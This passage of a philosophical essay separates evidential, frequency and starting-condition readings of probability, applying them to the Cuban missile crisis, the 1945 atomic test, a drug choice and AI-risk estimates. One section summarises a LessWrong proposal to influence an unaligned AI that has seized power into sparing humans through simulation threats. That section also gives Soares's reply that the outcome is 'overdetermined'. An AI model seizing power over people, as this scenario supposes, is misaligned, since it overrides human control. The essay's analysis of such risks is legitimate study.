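- Starting conditions: about a tenth of the slightly different ways in which the situation could have begun lead to disaster.

All three claims can be true in a deterministic world, but an inquiry has to check each one differently. To check the claim about evidence, it has to reconstruct what people had measured and what their theories implied. The good outcome hardly counts against this claim, just as one half could still be the right probability for Ana after her covered coin had landed. To check the claim about frequency, the inquiry has to decide which cases are similar and then count them. To check the claim about starting conditions, it needs a physical model or repeated trials, as with coin tosses, and it has to decide how much to vary the start.

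### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Bostrom (2002) mentions, in a footnote to *Existential Risks*, a report that President Kennedy put the probability of a nuclear war between the two countries "somewhere between one out of three and even". The estimate may well have been reasonable as a statement about evidence, since Kennedy could not know what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept.

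The frequency of war in similar crises is much lower, because no crisis between nuclear powers has led to nuclear war. Suppose historians count ten crises as serious as this one. If each had a probability of one third of ending in nuclear war, the probability that none would is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. If each had a probability of one tenth, it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Ten peaceful endings would be strong evidence against one third as the typical figure and weak evidence against one tenth. The count depends on which crises historians call similar, and no other was quite like the Cuban crisis. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes how Martin Hellman used the frequency of smaller nuclear near misses to help estimate the probability of a crisis on that scale.

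Applied to this crisis, the claim about starting conditions concerns how often war would have followed if the weather, the route of a patrol or an adviser's mood had been slightly different at the beginning of October. If both leaders had firmly resolved to back down before it came to war, nearly all of these variations would have ended in peace. The share leading to war might have been 1%, even though Kennedy's evidence supported a probability of one third. If peace depended on one tired officer's decision, the share could have been far higher than anyone in Washington had reason to think. Historians who argue about how close the world came to war are mostly arguing about this share. They look for moments when a small change would have mattered, but nobody can rerun the crisis to measure the share.

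So the evidence may have supported a one-third probability of war, although fewer than one in ten similar crises end in war and one in a hundred slightly different beginnings would have led to war. These figures do not contradict one another.

### The first atomic test

Before the first atomic bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, some people worried that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom says we now know this was physically impossible, but he still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, his term for a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. By the probability of a bad outcome he means the "best current subjective estimate", and he thinks there is a risk if that estimate is above zero given the knowledge available at the time.

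Only the evidence the scientists had supports a positive probability that the first nuclear test would ignite the air. No change in the wind, the humidity or the details of the bomb would have ignited it, and none of the many later nuclear tests did. The scientists' uncertainty also differed from that of a gambler who does not know the exact speed of the roulette wheel, because they had to work out what the laws of nature allow.

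In 1945, a physicist who gave ignition a probability of one in a thousand did not believe that the air would ignite, and one who said "we cannot yet rule this out" was telling the truth. This counts against the objection that there was no risk, only a false belief in one. The objection also goes too far if it rests on the fact that the disaster could not have happened. In a deterministic world, the laws and the past rule out every disaster that does not happen, so someone who survives Russian roulette would have run no risk by playing.

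A more careful critic could reserve the word "risk" for cases in which a slightly different start would have led to disaster. The game of Russian roulette was risky, because a slightly harder spin could have killed the player, as about a sixth of possible spins do. The 1945 test was not, because no slightly different start would have ignited the atmosphere. This usage is coherent, but it would not have helped the scientists at the time, because they did not yet know that no such start would cause ignition. If they were 99.9% sure that ignition was impossible and otherwise expected it to happen, their probability of disaster was 0.1%. Bostrom accepts that "objectively there was no chance" but holds that decisions must rest on people's best estimate.

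Bostrom's account needs to limit whose estimates count. If any subjective probability were enough, a prophet who feared that a solar eclipse would end the world would make every eclipse an existential risk. Bostrom's appeal to available knowledge seems meant to exclude this. The account also implies that a calculation can reduce a risk without changing anything about the bomb. That sounds odd but is harmless, because the calculation changes only what people have reason to fear.

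### Choosing between actions

Bostrom remarks that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can greatly raise or lower its probability. A person choosing between two actions therefore needs the probability of each outcome given each action, not just a single probability of disaster.

Suppose that a drug is available for a dangerous infection, and that patients with the same symptoms fall into three groups which no doctor can tell apart:

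| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Recovers | Recovers |
| 30% | Recovers | Dies |
| 10% | Dies | Dies |

In a deterministic world, each patient's body already fixes which group they belong to. But a patient who knows only the symptoms has a 90% probability of recovering with the drug and a 60% probability without it. Let recovery be worth 100 points and death 0, and let the drug's side effects cost 5 points. The expected value of each choice is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities:

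Drug: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

No drug: 0.6 × 100 = 60

The patient should take the drug, although it will make no difference to 70% of those who take it.

Laplace's intelligence, which assigns only probabilities of zero and one, would recommend the drug only to the middle group. If a perfect test could identify the groups, the average result would rise to 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.1 × 0, or 88.5 points, so the test would be worth up to 3.5 points to a patient. Without the test, the zeros and ones do not help the patient, who does not know which of them apply.

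The patient's choice is determined too. Suppose the patient will take the drug. Someone already certain of this could not use the usual formula to calculate the probability of recovery without the drug, because that would require dividing by zero. But people who are still deliberating are not certain what they will do, and in any case the probability can be calculated just from how the infection develops in a body without the drug. A chess program similarly follows fixed rules, and it chooses a move by calculating the results of many moves it will never make.

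The two probabilities must also describe the drug's effect. If doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, hospital records might show more deaths among those who took it, and a patient who mistook that difference for the drug's effect would refuse a drug that works.

Since probabilities matter to choices in this way, some people would replace them with choices altogether. One comment in the discussion *probabilities are not the right concept* declines to give probabilities for certain confusing philosophical questions and asks instead which bet or action is at stake. Another objects that winning hypothetical bets is a different idea from measuring how likely something is. Human extinction supports this objection, because people can reasonably ask how probable it is even though, as Bostrom notes, a bet on it can never pay out.

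### Effort when the outcome is nearly fixed

An exchange on the website LessWrong concerned whether effort makes sense when the laws of physics have almost settled the result. It began with *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024), which proposed that if humans survive the development of advanced AI, they could later run simulations of worlds like ours and reward the AIs that leave the simulated people alive. An AI that had seized power might then spare real people, in case it was in such a simulation.

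The post also answers earlier objections by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubted that humans survive in many branches of the quantum universe. Soares wrote that someone can give humanity a 20% chance of survival without thinking that humanity survives in 20% of the branches starting from the present. Soares guessed that the result is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that humanity survives in either nearly all branches or nearly none, and the 20% measures uncertainty about which. To show how quickly the share of surviving branches could shrink, Soares imagined that survival required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with a probability of one half, which would make the share 2^(−75), or about one in 4 × 10²².

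In the comments under the post, Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if the outcome was so nearly fixed, and suggested that earning money to buy malaria bednets might do more good. Soares answered (*All of So8res's Comments + Replies*) that the result is probably overdetermined one way or the other, "but we're not sure which way yet". Soares then asked whether someone in a fully deterministic universe, unsure whether that universe would live or die, should give up merely because the answer was determined. Matolcsi replied that quantum events had also decided whether Soares or a less gifted sibling was born, so if all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the probability of success by at most 2^(−75), Soares's life's work could not change it by more than that.

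Soares is right that determinism alone is no reason to give up. The patient's recovery is determined, but taking the drug is still the better choice. Matolcsi's reply differs from the Idle Argument because it relies on a stronger claim than determinism, namely that the outcome is overdetermined. An outcome is overdetermined if it would have been the same even if many things had gone differently. The flood at Ashby was determined but not overdetermined, because of the gate. The flood at Barton was overdetermined as far as anyone at the dam was concerned, so effort there on the day of the storm was useless, even for someone unsure whether Barton would flood.

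Matolcsi's inference is sound if quantum events vary Soares's work without otherwise affecting the outcome. Suppose the work is missing from one branch in a thousand, for reasons unrelated to anything else that matters, and humanity survives in at most 2^(−75) of all branches. Even if every surviving branch lacked the work, humanity would survive in at most 1,000 × 2^(−75) of the branches without it, so the work changes the probability of survival by less than 10⁻¹⁹. The inference can fail if the action hardly varies across branches. For example, if hardly any quantum event would have led the operator at Ashby to open the gate, nearly every branch contains a flood, even though opening the gate would have prevented it.

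The argument's weakest premise is the one about 50 years. Soares had said that the claim about 75 quantum events was much more likely to be true over years than over decades, because over decades quantum events can change which people are born. Matolcsi's example of Soares's own birth therefore covers a period for which Soares had not made the claim with any confidence. The argument can still be made for shorter periods, since chance events also affect who falls ill and loses weeks of work this year. Soares accepted that a small amount of luck could still save humanity in some plausible worlds, and that people's choices are meaningful because of the worlds where survival depends on them.

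This concession makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Suppose that someone gives 98% credence to the outcome being overdetermined, for better or worse, and 2% to its being sensitive to effort. Suppose also that in a sensitive world their career would raise the probability of survival by one in a million. Their expected contribution is

0.02 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 in 100 million,

which for eight billion people comes to 160 lives. Nearly all of it comes from the 2%. Uncertainty about which way an overdetermined outcome will go contributes nothing, whereas uncertainty about whether it is overdetermined contributes a great deal. Whether bednets would do more good depends on these made-up numbers, and the two writers had no agreed way to replace them with better ones.

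### Events without precedent

Evidence can support a fairly precise probability even for an event nobody has seen. Astronomers have never watched an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but they can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Rowe and Beard quote an estimate of about one in ten million for the annual chance of an impact large enough to cause human extinction. For other catastrophes, the evidence may not support any particular number. This uncertainty doesn't come from determinism, since it would remain if the laws of physics were chancy.

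We can't measure how often humans go extinct, and if they had, nobody would have been left to record it. Rowe and Beard report that most people who study such risks therefore treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' rule. But the rule requires a starting probability from somewhere else, and it moves people towards agreement only if their theories predict different evidence. Suppose one theory predicts ten quiet years followed by a catastrophe, and another predicts no catastrophe at all. After nine quiet years the likelihood ratio is 1, so two people who began with odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 between the two theories still hold those odds.

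AI is the standard current example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, as a subjective assessment with no standard method. "Doom" can mean anything from extinction to the collapse of civilisation, and a probability can change enormously depending on which event is chosen. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about ordinary harms from AI systems, which may be unlikely in any single interaction but frequent across a population. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 is almost certain to occur somewhere in a million conversations.

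Engineers often estimate the probability of a rare accident by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If a catastrophe needs four steps, and the evidence shows only that each has a probability between 10% and 50% given the previous ones, the catastrophe's probability lies anywhere between 0.01% and 6.25%. For catastrophic AI scenarios, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that people dispute the structure of the steps as well as the numbers. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) says some harms from advanced AI may even be events that nobody has thought of yet. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that uncertainty about the possible states of the world affects any estimate of AI doom.

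One response is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator might put the chance of an AI model producing false information at between 25% and 50%, instead of 40%. Rowe and Beard cite a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If the annual figure stayed the same for 50 years, the probability of at least one such war would be about 0.05% at the lower end and 97% at the upper end. Rowe and Beard conclude that an upper bound of 7% is a reason to pay more attention to the risk, although policymakers may take such a wide range to mean that so little is known that they can ignore it.

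They also note that such estimates affect the risk being estimated. People who overestimate a danger may work harder to prevent it and so make it less likely. A forecast should therefore include its assumptions about what people will do, as in the patient's decision.

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. In the drug example, taking the drug adds 100 points for each patient who needs it and subtracts 5 points for every patient, so it is the better choice whenever more than 5% of patients need it. A doctor who knew only that the share was between 10% and 40% could recommend the drug with confidence. If the range were 1% to 40%, the choice would depend on which end the doctor used. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes both policies for regulators, who can use the upper end to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules.
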